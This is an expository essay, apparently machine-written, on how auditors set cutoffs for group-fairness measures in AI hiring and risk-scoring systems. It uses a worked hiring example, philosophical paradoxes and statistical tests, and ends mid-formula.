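# Cutoffs for group discrimination in AI systems, and why probability alone does not justify them

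## How a definition of group fairness acquires a cutoff

Group fairness requires an AI system to treat groups of people, such as men and women, alike on some stated quantity. Employers, lenders and courts use such systems to sort applicants and defendants. To check for group fairness, auditors compute a rate for each group, such as the share of applicants the system shortlists for a job. Most formal definitions of group fairness require the two rates to be equal, but in practice they almost never are. So the auditor combines them into one number, usually a difference or a ratio, and passes the system if the rates are close enough to equal by that measure. The cutoff is the value at which the verdict changes from fair to unfair.

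Computing a measure of group fairness is easier than justifying a cutoff for it. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness*, accept that some deviation from exact equality is necessary in practice, but observe that the amount allowed rarely has a logical interpretation, which leaves people guessing when they have to set it. A cutoff is needed because exact equality is unworkable, for reasons that take a few definitions to explain.

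### Rates, and two ways of setting them equal

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a few classes, such as "shortlist" or "reject". A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic covered by anti-discrimination law or policy, such as sex or race. Suppose a hiring classifier receives 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It shortlists 500 people from A (50%) and 420 from B (42%).

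Those two percentages are positive rates. The positive rate is one example of a base measure, meaning a quantity that an auditor computes separately for each group before comparing anything. It requires only the system's decisions. Two other common base measures also require the truth about each applicant. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the system shortlists anyway, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects. In hiring that truth is hard to get. Old hiring records show whom a manager chose, which may differ from who could do the job, and Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, use hiring as their example of a setting without it. Suppose all the same that the employer knows who is qualified, and that the counts come out like this:

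| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 400 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 450 | 360 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 50 | 60 |
| Shortlisted in all | 500 | 420 |

The false positive rate is 10% in both groups (50 of 500 and 60 of 600). The false negative rate is also 10% in both, so the true positive rate, the share of qualified people the system identifies, is 90% in both.

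A probabilistic definition of fairness sets two conditional probabilities equal, one for each group. Write Ŷ = 1 when the system shortlists an applicant and Y = 1 when the applicant is qualified. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is the condition

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B).

In words, an applicant from either group has the same chance of making the shortlist. Equalized odds is the condition

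P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group B), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Here qualified applicants have the same chance of being hired whichever group they belong to, and so do unqualified applicants. The hiring system therefore satisfies equalized odds exactly, though it violates demographic parity.

Each definition has a known weakness. Makhlouf and colleagues note that an employer can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully from one group and at random from the other. They also give a case against equalized odds. If 16 of 20 men and 2 of 20 women are qualified and there are nine jobs, the definition permits eight offers to men and one to a woman, which may well preserve the gap that produced those numbers.

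When a system does not meet a definition of group fairness, a measure of discrimination gives the size of the violation. The rate difference is the larger base measure minus the smaller, here 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08. The impact ratio is the smaller divided by the larger, 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. Both formulas also work on false positive rates or any other base measure.

### Why exact equality is not a workable demand

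Chance alone almost guarantees a gap. Even if the system gave every applicant in both groups the same 46% chance of being shortlisted, the probability that it would shortlist exactly as many people from A as from B, out of 1,000 each, would be under 2%. Small groups also limit which shares are possible. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two qualified people in one group and three in the other. The system can select none, half or all of the two, and none, a third, two thirds or all of the three, so the shares match only if it selects all the qualified people or none of them.

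If a system's true and false positive rates are equal across groups in a sample, they are almost certainly not exactly equal in the population. Woodworth and colleagues therefore replace equalized odds with an approximate version, in which the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates must each be at most some number α. They propose a test that distinguishes a system with no gap from one with a gap of at least α. The sample size that guarantees the test's reliability grows with 1/α², so halving α quadruples it, and no finite sample is enough when α = 0.

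There is some evidence that trying to close a gap that is already small can widen it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied a standard correction to models in eight evaluations, from lending to education. The correction widened the gap in three of the four cases where the model began with a rate difference below 0.05. Four cases are very few, but the result is what one would expect if much of a small gap is noise.

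Accuracy is the reason people cite most often, but it is weaker than it sounds because the argument concerns demographic parity. A flawless screen would shortlist the 500 qualified people in group A and the 400 in group B, which violates demographic parity. Shortlisting the same number from each group, whether 400, 500 or anything in between, means at least 100 wrong decisions. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) shows more generally that when the groups differ in their share of true positives, no system that satisfies demographic parity can have a small error on both groups. A flawless screen does, however, satisfy equalized odds automatically.

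The measured losses in accuracy are also modest. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) reports them for several datasets, averaged over selection rates from 1% to 100%. Enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy by 0 to 2.6 percentage points, and enforcing equal true positive rates lowered it by at most 0.8. These are averages, and the loss depended heavily on how many people the system could select. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, points to work in which extra data, or a correction for bias in existing data, improved both accuracy and fairness. So accuracy may justify some slack in a particular case, but only after somebody has measured the loss in that case.

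### When the definitions conflict

The remaining obstacle is that the definitions exclude one another whenever the groups differ in their true outcomes. In the hiring example 50% of group A is qualified and 40% of group B. The literature calls this share the base rate (no relation to a base measure). Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the conflict in a few lines. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then its positive rate is

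q = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR.

For group A this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, and for group B 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Now hold TPR and FPR equal across the groups, as equalized odds requires, and subtract:

q_A − q_B = (p_A − p_B) · (TPR − FPR) = 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.

The whole rate difference in the example comes from this product. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the system shortlists unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, so it identifies qualified people no better than a random draw would.

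A similar conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that gives US courts a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that any given score went with the same rate of reoffending whether the defendants were Black or white. Both statements can be true at once. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows why, and the hiring numbers are enough to follow the proof. Suppose the system gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and that among applicants with a score of 0.7, say, 70% are qualified. A group's average score must then equal its base rate. Let x be the average score of unqualified applicants and y that of qualified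 ones, and require both to be the same in the two groups. Then

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for group A, and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4 for group B.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

Smola and Smola (2026) extend the result in *The Pokémon Theorem*. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three criteria: equal score distributions overall, equal score distributions given the true outcome, and equal meaning of a score across groups. They also prove that a system can meet every criterion on a finite list and still violate another if the two groups' data differ at all. They add that approximate fairness remains possible where exact fairness is not.

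In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found on five real datasets that allowing a small margin often leaves a large set of models that meet several supposedly incompatible criteria. If the hiring system treats group A as before but shortlists slightly more people from group B, raising B's true positive rate from 90% to 94% and its false positive rate from 10% to 14%, then B's positive rate becomes 0.4 × 0.94 + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.46. The groups now differ by 0.04 on all three base measures. Demographic parity and equalized odds can therefore both hold at a tolerance of 0.04, although no useful system here can satisfy both at a tolerance of zero.

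That is a strong argument for having a tolerance, but it doesn't settle how large the tolerance should be. Bell and colleagues leave that choice to the practitioner, saying that a gap in false positive rates of 2%, 5% or even 10% "may be satisfactory", depending on the use. Choosing the smallest tolerance that reconciles the criteria would allow the widest gaps between groups whose base rates already differ the most.

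### From an equation to an inequality

The usual relaxations turn the equals sign into an inequality. For positive rates q_A and q_B, an auditor may require

|q_A − q_B| ≤ δ, or min(q_A, q_B) / max(q_A, q_B) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here δ and ε are tolerances, the largest departures from equality that the auditor will accept. The two forms are not interchangeable, because rates of 50% and 42% have the same difference as rates of 10% and 2%, but the first pair has a ratio of 0.84 and the second a ratio of 0.20. Both forms ignore which group fares worse. Some auditors keep that information by fixing the order of the groups in advance. Narla, for example, always divides a designated group's rate by that of a reference group.

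Only a few values are in use. Carey and Wu (2022) report in *The Fairness Field Guide* that ε is often 0.2, to match the four-fifths rule, a US enforcement guideline for employee selection. The software package *fairmodels* (2021) defaults to the rule's 0.8 for every base measure it compares, including error rates, though users are advised to consider whether their own case calls for a different value. Narla uses 0.8 for the ratio and 0.1 for the difference, and calls both research conventions.

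A cutoff on a disparity is easily confused with a score threshold, because both are called thresholds. Many classifiers compute a score for each applicant and shortlist everyone above a certain score, say 0.5. Moving this score threshold changes who gets an interview, and usually also changes the positive rates, the rate difference and the impact ratio. Moving the cutoff on the disparity changes the auditor's verdict on the system but no applicant's result. The correction that Narla tested sets a separate score threshold for each group to reduce the disparity.

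### One system, several verdicts

The table below shows whether the hiring system satisfies four commonly used rules. The last column gives the fewest people the system could shortlist from group B and still satisfy each rule if it shortlists 500 from group A.

| Rule | Result for the hiring system | Verdict | Fewest from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule (impact ratio at least 0.80) | 0.84 | Passes | 400 |
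| Rate difference below 0.10 | 0.08 | Passes | 401 |
| Rate difference at most 0.05 | 0.08 | Fails | 450 |
| Significance test at the 5% level | z ≈ 3.6 | Significant gap | 457 |

The z in the last row is the rate difference divided by the gap that chance typically produces, and values beyond about 2 count as significant at that level.

All four rows use the same data, and their counts are correct. The second and third rows also use the same measure of discrimination and differ only in the tolerance. The first two rows nearly agree only because group A's rate is 50%, and a fifth of that is 0.10. At a rate of 20%, the four-fifths rule would allow a difference of just 0.04. The strictest rule requires 57 more places on the shortlist for people from group B than the most lenient one. All four rules start from demographic parity, which requires 500 places and gives no basis for choosing among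 the smaller numbers.

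## The argument that probability does not supply the cutoff

Demographic parity does not help an auditor choose between 400 and 457 places for group B. In a short section titled "Why not stick to probabilities?", Krasanakis and Papadopoulos attribute this difficulty to the reasoning that leads from the definition to the verdict. Applied to the hiring system, that reasoning has four steps.

1. A definition of fairness, here demographic parity, equates two probabilities.
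2. The rates turn out to be 50% and 42%, so the auditor chooses a way to compare them. Subtraction gives a rate difference of 0.08.
3. The auditor chooses how small a difference is small enough, say anything below 0.10.
4. Since 0.08 is below 0.10, the auditor calls the system fair, although it does not meet the definition in step 1.

The problem is in steps 2 and 3, where Krasanakis and Papadopoulos call the comparison arbitrary and the criterion ad hoc. They describe the whole move as "a violation of logical consistency". They also object to methods designed to stay closer to probability theory. A statistical test measures how easily chance alone could have produced the gap, and differential fairness limits how far the probability of any outcome may differ between groups. Someone must still choose a cutoff for each, and Krasanakis and Papadopoulos consider that cutoff hard to justify too,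 especially when people reuse it in a new context without consulting anyone there.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a test and describes its cutoff as "no longer arbitrary" because it follows from the test and the significance level and adjusts to the size of the group. That is true of the cutoff on the gap, but somebody still has to choose the significance level, which raises the same problem.

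The four steps accurately describe common practice. Whether they violate logical consistency depends on what that phrase means, and it can mean at least three things: that the word "fair" changes meaning along the way, that closeness lacks the logical properties of equality, or that the cutoff does not follow from the definition.

### One word with two definitions

If the auditor keeps the definition from step 1 throughout, the argument is inconsistent in the strict sense, because it contains a contradiction. That definition makes the system fair if and only if the two rates are equal. They are unequal, so the system is unfair, yet the auditor calls it fair. Presumably no auditor believes both. Instead, the meaning of "fair" changes from "equal rates" in step 1 to "rates less than 0.10 apart" in step 4.

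This is easy to fix by including the tolerance in the definition from the start. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026), a paper on models of moving objects, defines statistical parity as a gap of at most ε. If ε is 0.05, probabilities of 60% and 56% satisfy the definition, but 60% and 52% do not. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise distinguishes a real but acceptable gap from a violation, and has the auditor set the boundary in advance. In both approaches, "fair" means the same thing in the definition and the verdict.

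This is the best reply to Krasanakis and Papadopoulos. For any two probabilities and any tolerance δ, the statement

|q_A − q_B| ≤ δ

is either true or false, and it belongs to probability theory as much as q_A = q_B does. They grant most of this themselves. Later in the same section they say that relaxed definitions need not violate logical consistency and may simply be slightly different definitions of fairness, so long as people understand what falling short of equality amounts to. (They hope to supply that understanding by deriving it from people's judgements with fuzzy logic.)

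The relaxed definition lacks some properties of the exact one. Under exact demographic parity, an applicant's result carries no information about the applicant's group. With 1,000 applicants from each group, half the people on the shortlist and half the people off it would come from A. In the actual system, 54% of the people on the shortlist come from A (500 of 920), compared with 46% of those off it (500 of 1,080). So an auditor who adopts demographic parity because it makes results independent of group cannot claim that independence for a system that passed at a tolerance. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos make the general point that a relaxed definition does not exactly satisfy the theoretical properties that motivated the original.

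Auditors therefore do change the meaning of "fair" if they announce the exact definition and apply the approximate one. The fault is in how they report the audit, and they can correct it by stating the tolerance.

### Close to close is not always close

Closeness, unlike equality, is not transitive, so two groups' rates can each be close to a third group's without being close to each other. Suppose a third group, C, also applies to the employer, and the system shortlists 46% of its members. With a tolerance of 0.05, A (0.50) is close to C (0.46) and C is close to B (0.42), but A and B are 0.08 apart and fail.

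As a result, the verdict can depend on which groups the auditor compares. The system passes if the auditor compares each of the other groups with C, but fails if the reference group is A. The choice could not matter if the rates had to be exactly equal. Permitted differences can also add up over time. An employer who compares group B's rate only with the previous year's, and accepts any fall of up to 0.05, could take that rate from 0.50 to 0.30 in four years without failing a check.

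A smaller tolerance doesn't solve this problem. Suppose closeness were transitive and any two rates within 0.05 counted as close. Then 0 would be close to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.10, and so on, so after twenty steps 0 would be close to 1. A system that shortlisted everybody from one group and nobody from the other would pass. To make closeness transitive without requiring exact equality, we have to sort the rates into separate classes, such as bands five percentage points wide, and count rates as close only if they share a band. With a band edge at 0.45, rates of 0.449 and 0.451 would not count as close, but rates of 0.451 and 0.499 would.

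So closeness does not behave like equality, but this is not a contradiction, and economists have had a rigorous theory of such relations since the 1950s. The theory began with a problem about preferences. Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010) retells the standard example, in which somebody prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. In a row of 401 cups, where the first has one cube and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, the drinker will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but will still prefer the first cup to the last.

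Theories of preference had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, which this drinker's is not. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the assumption and gave axioms for a preference relation of this kind, the semiorder. The resulting theory is substantially equivalent to one in which each person has a just noticeable difference, the smallest change in utility that he or she can detect. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved a neat version for finite sets. In Suzuki's statement of it, given any positive number δ, a relation ≻ is a semiorder exactly when there is a numerical scale u such that

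x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ.

When u is the shortlisting rate, this is the auditor's rule. One group is ahead of another if its rate is higher by more than δ, and two groups are close if neither is ahead. The axioms also restrict which groups can be close to each other. For instance, if group A is ahead of B and B is ahead of D, no group can be close to both A and D, because the rates of A and D differ by more than 2δ.

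Luce's theory allows the just noticeable difference to vary with the level of utility. The four-fifths rule is similar, since the rate difference it allows shrinks as the rates get lower. But the two thresholds have different sources. A just noticeable difference is a fact about the coffee drinker, and anyone can measure it with enough taste tests. Anyone who reads the audit can already notice the gap between 50% and 42%. The auditor needs to know whether that gap is acceptable, which can't be settled by measuring what people notice.

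### The heap and the shortlist

The coffee example is related to the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

The same argument applies to a shortlist. A system that shortlists 500 people from each group satisfies demographic parity, so we can call it fair. Removing one person from group B surely cannot make a fair system unfair. But if that is true of each of 500 successive removals, a system that shortlists 500 people from group A and nobody from B is also fair. To avoid this conclusion, we have to accept that one of the removals makes the system unfair, though it is hard to believe this of any particular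 removal.

A cutoff sets a precise boundary. Under the four-fifths rule, the system passes with 400 people from group B and fails with 399. Any precise boundary for a vague word has a sharp edge like this, so the edge alone does not make a cutoff arbitrary. Philosophers disagree about what to make of such edges. Frege and Russell thought vagueness was a defect that an ideal language would remove, and an auditor who sets a cutoff does roughly what they recommended. Epistemicists hold that vague words already have sharp boundaries, but that we cannot find out where they are. If they are right, there is a correct cutoff for "fair", but an auditor cannot use it.

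Supervaluationists have a more helpful proposal, which counts a statement as true if it is true on every admissible way of making the vague word precise, and as false if it is false on every one. If the admissible ways of making "fair" precise are the four rules that opened this discussion, which required at least 400, 401, 450 and 457 people from group B, then a system that shortlists 460 people from B is fair and one that shortlists 390 is unfair. The actual system, with 420, passes two of the rules and fails the other two, so it is a borderline case, which seems sensible. However, the proposal assumes that somebody has already settled which rules are admissible. The vagueness of "fair" doesn't explain why a rule that required only 300 is excluded.

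This suggests that an auditor does not have to defend the exact cutoff. No one needs a reason for requiring 450 places rather than 451, since the sorites paradox arises for every vague word and people use such words without trouble. But an auditor does need a reason for requiring 450 rather than 400, because fifty people's interviews depend on the difference.

### Passing every stage and failing overall

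Small gaps can also accumulate when one decision follows another. Suppose the shortlist is only the first of three stages, and that the later ones go like this:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio | Rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 500 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Interview | 200 of 500 | 143 of 420 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Job offer | 100 of 200 | 61 of 143 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
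| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 | 61 of 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

Every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it badly because impact ratios multiply. Three ratios of 0.85 give 0.85³, or about 0.61. Exact equality at each stage would have produced equality overall, since three ratios of 1 give 1. To guarantee an overall ratio of 0.8, three stages with equal ratios would each need about 0.93. The right cutoff for one stage thus depends on how many others there are, and an employer whose process fails as a whole might get it to pass by auditing each stage separately.

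With the rate difference, the opposite happens. At a tolerance of 0.05, all three stages fail but the whole process passes, because both final rates are small (10% and 6.1%). An auditor therefore cannot infer from the results for each stage whether the whole process passes, and the measure of discrimination determines whether that inference would wrongly pass or wrongly fail the process.

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, prove a multiplication rule of this kind for true positive rates. Suppose an employer deliberately favours a disadvantaged group to make up for past bias. If the group's qualified members are selected for interview at no less than 1.1 times the rate of the majority's qualified members, and then hired at no less than 1.2 times the rate, their overall hiring rate is at least 1.32 times as high. The proof assumes that the interview stage meets its target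 among people who are qualified *for the job*, but this condition often fails. The people choosing whom to interview may see only CVs, and an applicant with every skill the job needs can have a poor CV because they had no advice on writing one.

Suppose 100 people from each group can do the job, and 90 of those from A and 60 of those from B have good CVs. The employer interviews everyone with a good CV, then hires everyone at interview who can do the job. Each stage treats the two groups exactly alike by its own criterion. Yet 90% of the capable people in A get a job, compared with 60% of those in B. Neither stage allowed any tolerance, so exact equality at each stage can also fail to carry through to the whole process.

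*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an even simpler case. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance of a positive decision. In group A, half the people have a 50% chance and the other half are certain to get one, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice and needs only one success, the chance of succeeding in group B is 1 − 0.25², or 0.9375. In group A it is 0.75 for half the people and 1 for the rest, which averages 0.875. Each decision satisfies parity exactly, but together they produce a gap of 0.0625, enough to fail at a tolerance of 0.05. Dwork and Ilvento regard this particular failure as a technicality, because the second chance brings every pair of individuals closer together.

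Their other examples are harder to dismiss. In one, an advertiser of well-paid jobs bids to reach qualified men and qualified women equally often, but a seller of household goods on the same site outbids everyone for women's attention. The women see fewer job advertisements, although the job advertiser treated both groups alike. Their paper concludes that testing a system's components without understanding the whole is not a safe way to judge whether the system is fair. The unfairness can be worse when people drop out along the way and later decisions depend on who is left, as when a company hires a team and then promotes its best performer. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) found in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that, in such cases, the unfairness can be arbitrarily large after only two stages. Their result concerns individual fairness, the requirement that similar people have similar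 chances, so it doesn't transfer directly to group rates.

Chaining is therefore a weaker argument against cutoffs than it first appears. In a plain sequence of hiring stages, the tolerances cause the inequality at the end, because exact equality at each stage would have produced an equal outcome. In the CV example and the two-application example, even exact equality at each step does not guarantee an equal outcome. In all these cases, the practical lesson is to audit the outcome that people care about, such as the job offer, as well as the steps that lead to it.

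### Accepting whatever is probable enough

A philosophical problem about belief has the same structure. In 1961 Henry Kyburg described a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is rational to believe anything with a probability of at least 0.999. Then it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If it is also rational to believe whatever follows from one's beliefs taken together, it is rational to believe that no ticket will win, even though one certainly will.

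The paradox arises from two principles. The Lockean thesis says that one should believe a claim if and only if it is probable enough, and belief closure says that rational belief extends to the logical consequences of what one believes. According to Lissia, in *Cut-off points for the rational believer*, most philosophers who have written on the paradox reject the Lockean thesis, while Kyburg kept it and gave up closure. Arithmetic supports Kyburg's choice. Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, points out that if twelve independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.28. An auditor who is 90% confident that each of twelve unrelated hiring systems is within the tolerance should therefore expect at least one to be outside it.

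For fairness cutoffs, giving up closure would mean treating a pass as a verdict on one pair of groups at one stage, which implies nothing about other pairs or the whole process. This seems the right way to treat tolerances, and it makes the examples of the three groups and the three stages no longer seem paradoxical. Giving up the threshold would mean reporting rates of 50% and 42% without a verdict. A researcher can stop there, but an employer has to decide whether to use the system, and a regulator has to decide whether to investigate it, so they are using a cutoff again as soon as they act on the report.

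Lissia argues that the lottery paradox is a version of the sorites. The belief that ticket 500 will lose is equivalent to the belief that, if the winner is not among the first 499 tickets, it is not among the first 500 either. A thousand such steps lead from "the winner is not among the first zero tickets" to "the winner is not among the first thousand tickets", which is all of them. Anyone who wants to keep closure has to break the chain somewhere, by declining to believe that a particular ticket will lose, even though its chances are the same as every other ticket's. An auditor who sorts rates into bands is in the same position, because the verdicts combine without contradiction but the edge of a band separates rates that hardly differ.

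The lottery differs from the fairness case in that it concerns uncertainty about what is true, whereas an auditor who knew both rates exactly would still need a fairness cutoff. More data can make the auditor surer that the gap is 0.08, but it does not affect whether a gap of that size is acceptable.

### What the probability axioms leave open

On the remaining reading, the cutoff does not follow from the definition. Under the axioms of probability, no probability is negative, the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. With these axioms and the counts, we can calculate what share of each group the system shortlists, or how that share depends on the error rates, but the axioms include no rule for comparing two groups.

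When two rates are equal, the choice of comparison hardly matters, because every sensible comparison shows that they are equal. The difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. When the rates are unequal, the results can differ. The hiring system's impact ratio is 0.84 for shortlisting. For rejection, where the rates are 50% and 58%, it is 0.86. A third option is to compare odds, meaning the chance of making the shortlist divided by the chance of missing it. The odds are 1 for group A and about 0.72 for group B, so their ratio is about 0.72. If the cutoff is 0.8, the system passes on the first two comparisons and fails on the third.

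The disagreement can be much larger. If two groups have shortlisting rates of 10% and 2%, the ratio of shortlisting rates is 0.20 and the ratio of rejection rates is 0.92. Shortlisting rates are equal exactly when rejection rates are equal, so demographic parity gives no reason to prefer either ratio.

The probability axioms and the measured rates also leave the cutoff open. The hiring system fails at a tolerance of 0.05 and passes at 0.10, but an auditor can adopt either tolerance without violating an axiom or getting the rates wrong. The axioms and the rates therefore cannot imply either one. This argument appears sound.

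If anything, the argument proves more than Krasanakis and Papadopoulos need. They complain that practices which relax the exact definition rely on reasons from outside probability theory, but the exact definition does too. It sets the tolerance at zero, and the axioms of probability don't require the rates of A and B to be equal or to be within 0.10 of each other. Demographic parity is defined using probabilities, but people who want equal rates want them for moral or legal reasons, such as a view about what employers owe to applicants.

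Zero has one advantage over other tolerances because it marks the same point on every measure, so someone with a good reason to want equality does not have to choose between differences, ratios and odds. Allowing a departure from equality requires choosing a measure and then an amount, and the original reason may not be enough to settle those choices. If unequal rates matter because they are a sign of biased selection, the tolerance should depend on how large a gap an unbiased process could produce. If they matter because people in group B lose interviews they should have had, the tolerance should depend on how many interviews they lose and how much that hurts them. There is no reason to expect these two tolerances to be the same.

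Papers that build a tolerance into their definitions tend to leave its size for someone else to decide. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* leaves the tolerance, ε, to be set for each application. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* tells the auditor to set it according to the legal, ethical or practical context. Bower and colleagues suggest that a human resources professional or a lawyer could set the factor by which to favour a group, and leave the problem of choosing it properly to later work. Epistemologists have made little more progress on how confident a person must be in order to believe something. Silva reports little agreement beyond placing the threshold between 0.5 and 1, and epistemologists also dispute whether it is the same in every context.

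"A violation of logical consistency" is therefore too strong. An auditor who states a measure and a tolerance, and does not treat closeness as equality, is not being inconsistent. The auditor still needs a reason for the choice of δ, which probability theory cannot provide. Fixing δ before seeing the data is good practice because it stops an auditor from picking a tolerance that the system happens to meet, but it does not justify the value chosen. An auditor who fixed δ at 0.30 in advance would pass a system that shortlisted 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

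## The case for letting statistical tests decide

An auditor who cannot justify a choice of the cutoff δ might hope to use a statistical test instead. For rates of 50% and 42%, the test estimates how often a gap at least that large would appear by chance if the system treated both groups alike. On this view, the auditor has no grounds for calling the system unfair if chance could easily have produced the gap; otherwise the difference is real, and no further cutoff seems necessary.

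*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* makes this case in detail. A fixed cutoff such as 0.10 is the same for groups of 10 and 10,000 people, although chance alone can push the small group's measured rate far from its true rate. Auditors who use one therefore raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The problem is worst for intersectional groups, which combine several characteristics (Black women over 50, say), because each added characteristic makes the groups smaller. The paper's lead author, Ferrara, repeats the argument in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), and calls comparing one number with a fixed threshold a fragile simplification.

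### How the method works

The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the true rates are equal and chance produced the measured gap. The auditor also sets a significance level, usually 5%, which is the accepted chance of declaring a disparity when the true rates are equal.

The next step is to count the people the system selected and rejected in the group, and the people it selected and rejected outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, which calculates z as the gap divided by its standard error (the gap that chance typically produces):

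z = (q_A − q_B) / √[ q_A(1 − q_A)/n_A + q_B(1 − q_B)/n_B ].

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. For the hiring system the standard error is about 0.022, so z is 0.08 / 0.022, about 3.6. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in 10,000. That is far below 5%, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true gap in 95% of repeated samples, runs from 0.036 to 0.124 and excludes zero.

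The formula is unreliable for small groups. If the system rejects both members of a group of two, the group's measured rate q is 0, so q(1 − q) is also 0, which amounts to treating the group's rate as known exactly. In the paper's income data, the formula gave one group of two people an interval from −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for so few people.

If any of the four counts is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian test. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the rates that seem plausible before anyone looks at the data. The default prior is flat, meaning it treats every combination of the four proportions as equally likely. The auditor updates the prior with the counts, uses a computer to draw many sets of proportions from the updated distribution, calculates the gap in each set, and keeps the middle 95% of the gaps. If that range excludes zero, the auditor reports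 a violation. For the group of two, the range is −0.190 to 0.488, which much better reflects how little can be learned from two people. If only 50 people from each group had applied to the employer, and the rates were the same, the range would be about −0.11 to 0.27 and the auditor would not report a violation.

The paper also calculates how large a group must be for an audit to detect a disadvantage. When a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members before an auditor can show a disadvantage at the 5% level, even if every member is rejected. This is roughly because the chance of 35 rejections in a row is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, and a 5% test allows 2.5% for error in each direction. When the system rejects half of all people, a group of ten needs nine rejections. Ferrara calls the region below the limit a "no-power zone". It matters in practice because many employers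 reject most of their applicants. An employer who shortlists one applicant in ten could turn away all 30 people from a small group, and the auditor would have no statistically significant disparity to report.

The paper compares its test with a fixed cutoff of 0.10 by training models on four public datasets, splitting each dataset at random 20 times, and auditing every split. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed cutoff gave a violation in roughly half the splits, while the test gave the same result in all of them. For one large group in the income data, the gap stayed below 0.10 but was still statistically significant. These results are good evidence that fixed cutoffs are unstable in small groups, but weaker evidence that the test's verdicts are right, since an auditor who never reported a disparity in a small group would be just as consistent. The paper also argues that no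 single cutoff on a rival measure, which weights each gap by group size, can separate "true violations from non-violations", but it defines the true violations as the ones its own test picked out.

### The same rates with more applicants

Suppose the employer's system shortlists 50% of group A and 42% of group B, however many people apply. The third column below gives the smallest gap that would be significant at the 5% level with A's rate held at 50%.

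| Applicants per group | z | Smallest significant gap | Result for 50% and 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.14 | Not significant |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.044 | Significant |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 0.014 | Significant |

So the test does have a cutoff on the gap. For rates near 50%, it is about 1.39/√n, where n is the number of applicants per group. A cutoff that shrinks as n grows makes sense if the auditor wants to know whether the gap is real. But it is an odd standard of fairness, because a member of group B has the same chance of an interview in all three rows. A system with 100 applicants per group can pass with a gap of 0.13, while one with a million per group fails with a gap of 0.002.

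A defender of tests can correctly reply that the first row shows only that the sample is too small to establish a disparity, not that the system is fair. But the auditor then needs to know how likely the test was to miss a real disparity. With 100 applicants per group and a true gap of 0.08, the chance of a significant result is only about 21%.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to avoid such audits by working out in advance how much data is enough. The auditor picks a gap τ that the audit should be able to detect and a gap U that is tolerable. With groups of equal size, each group needs about

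n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q_A(1 − q_A) + q_B(1 − q_B)] / (τ − U)²

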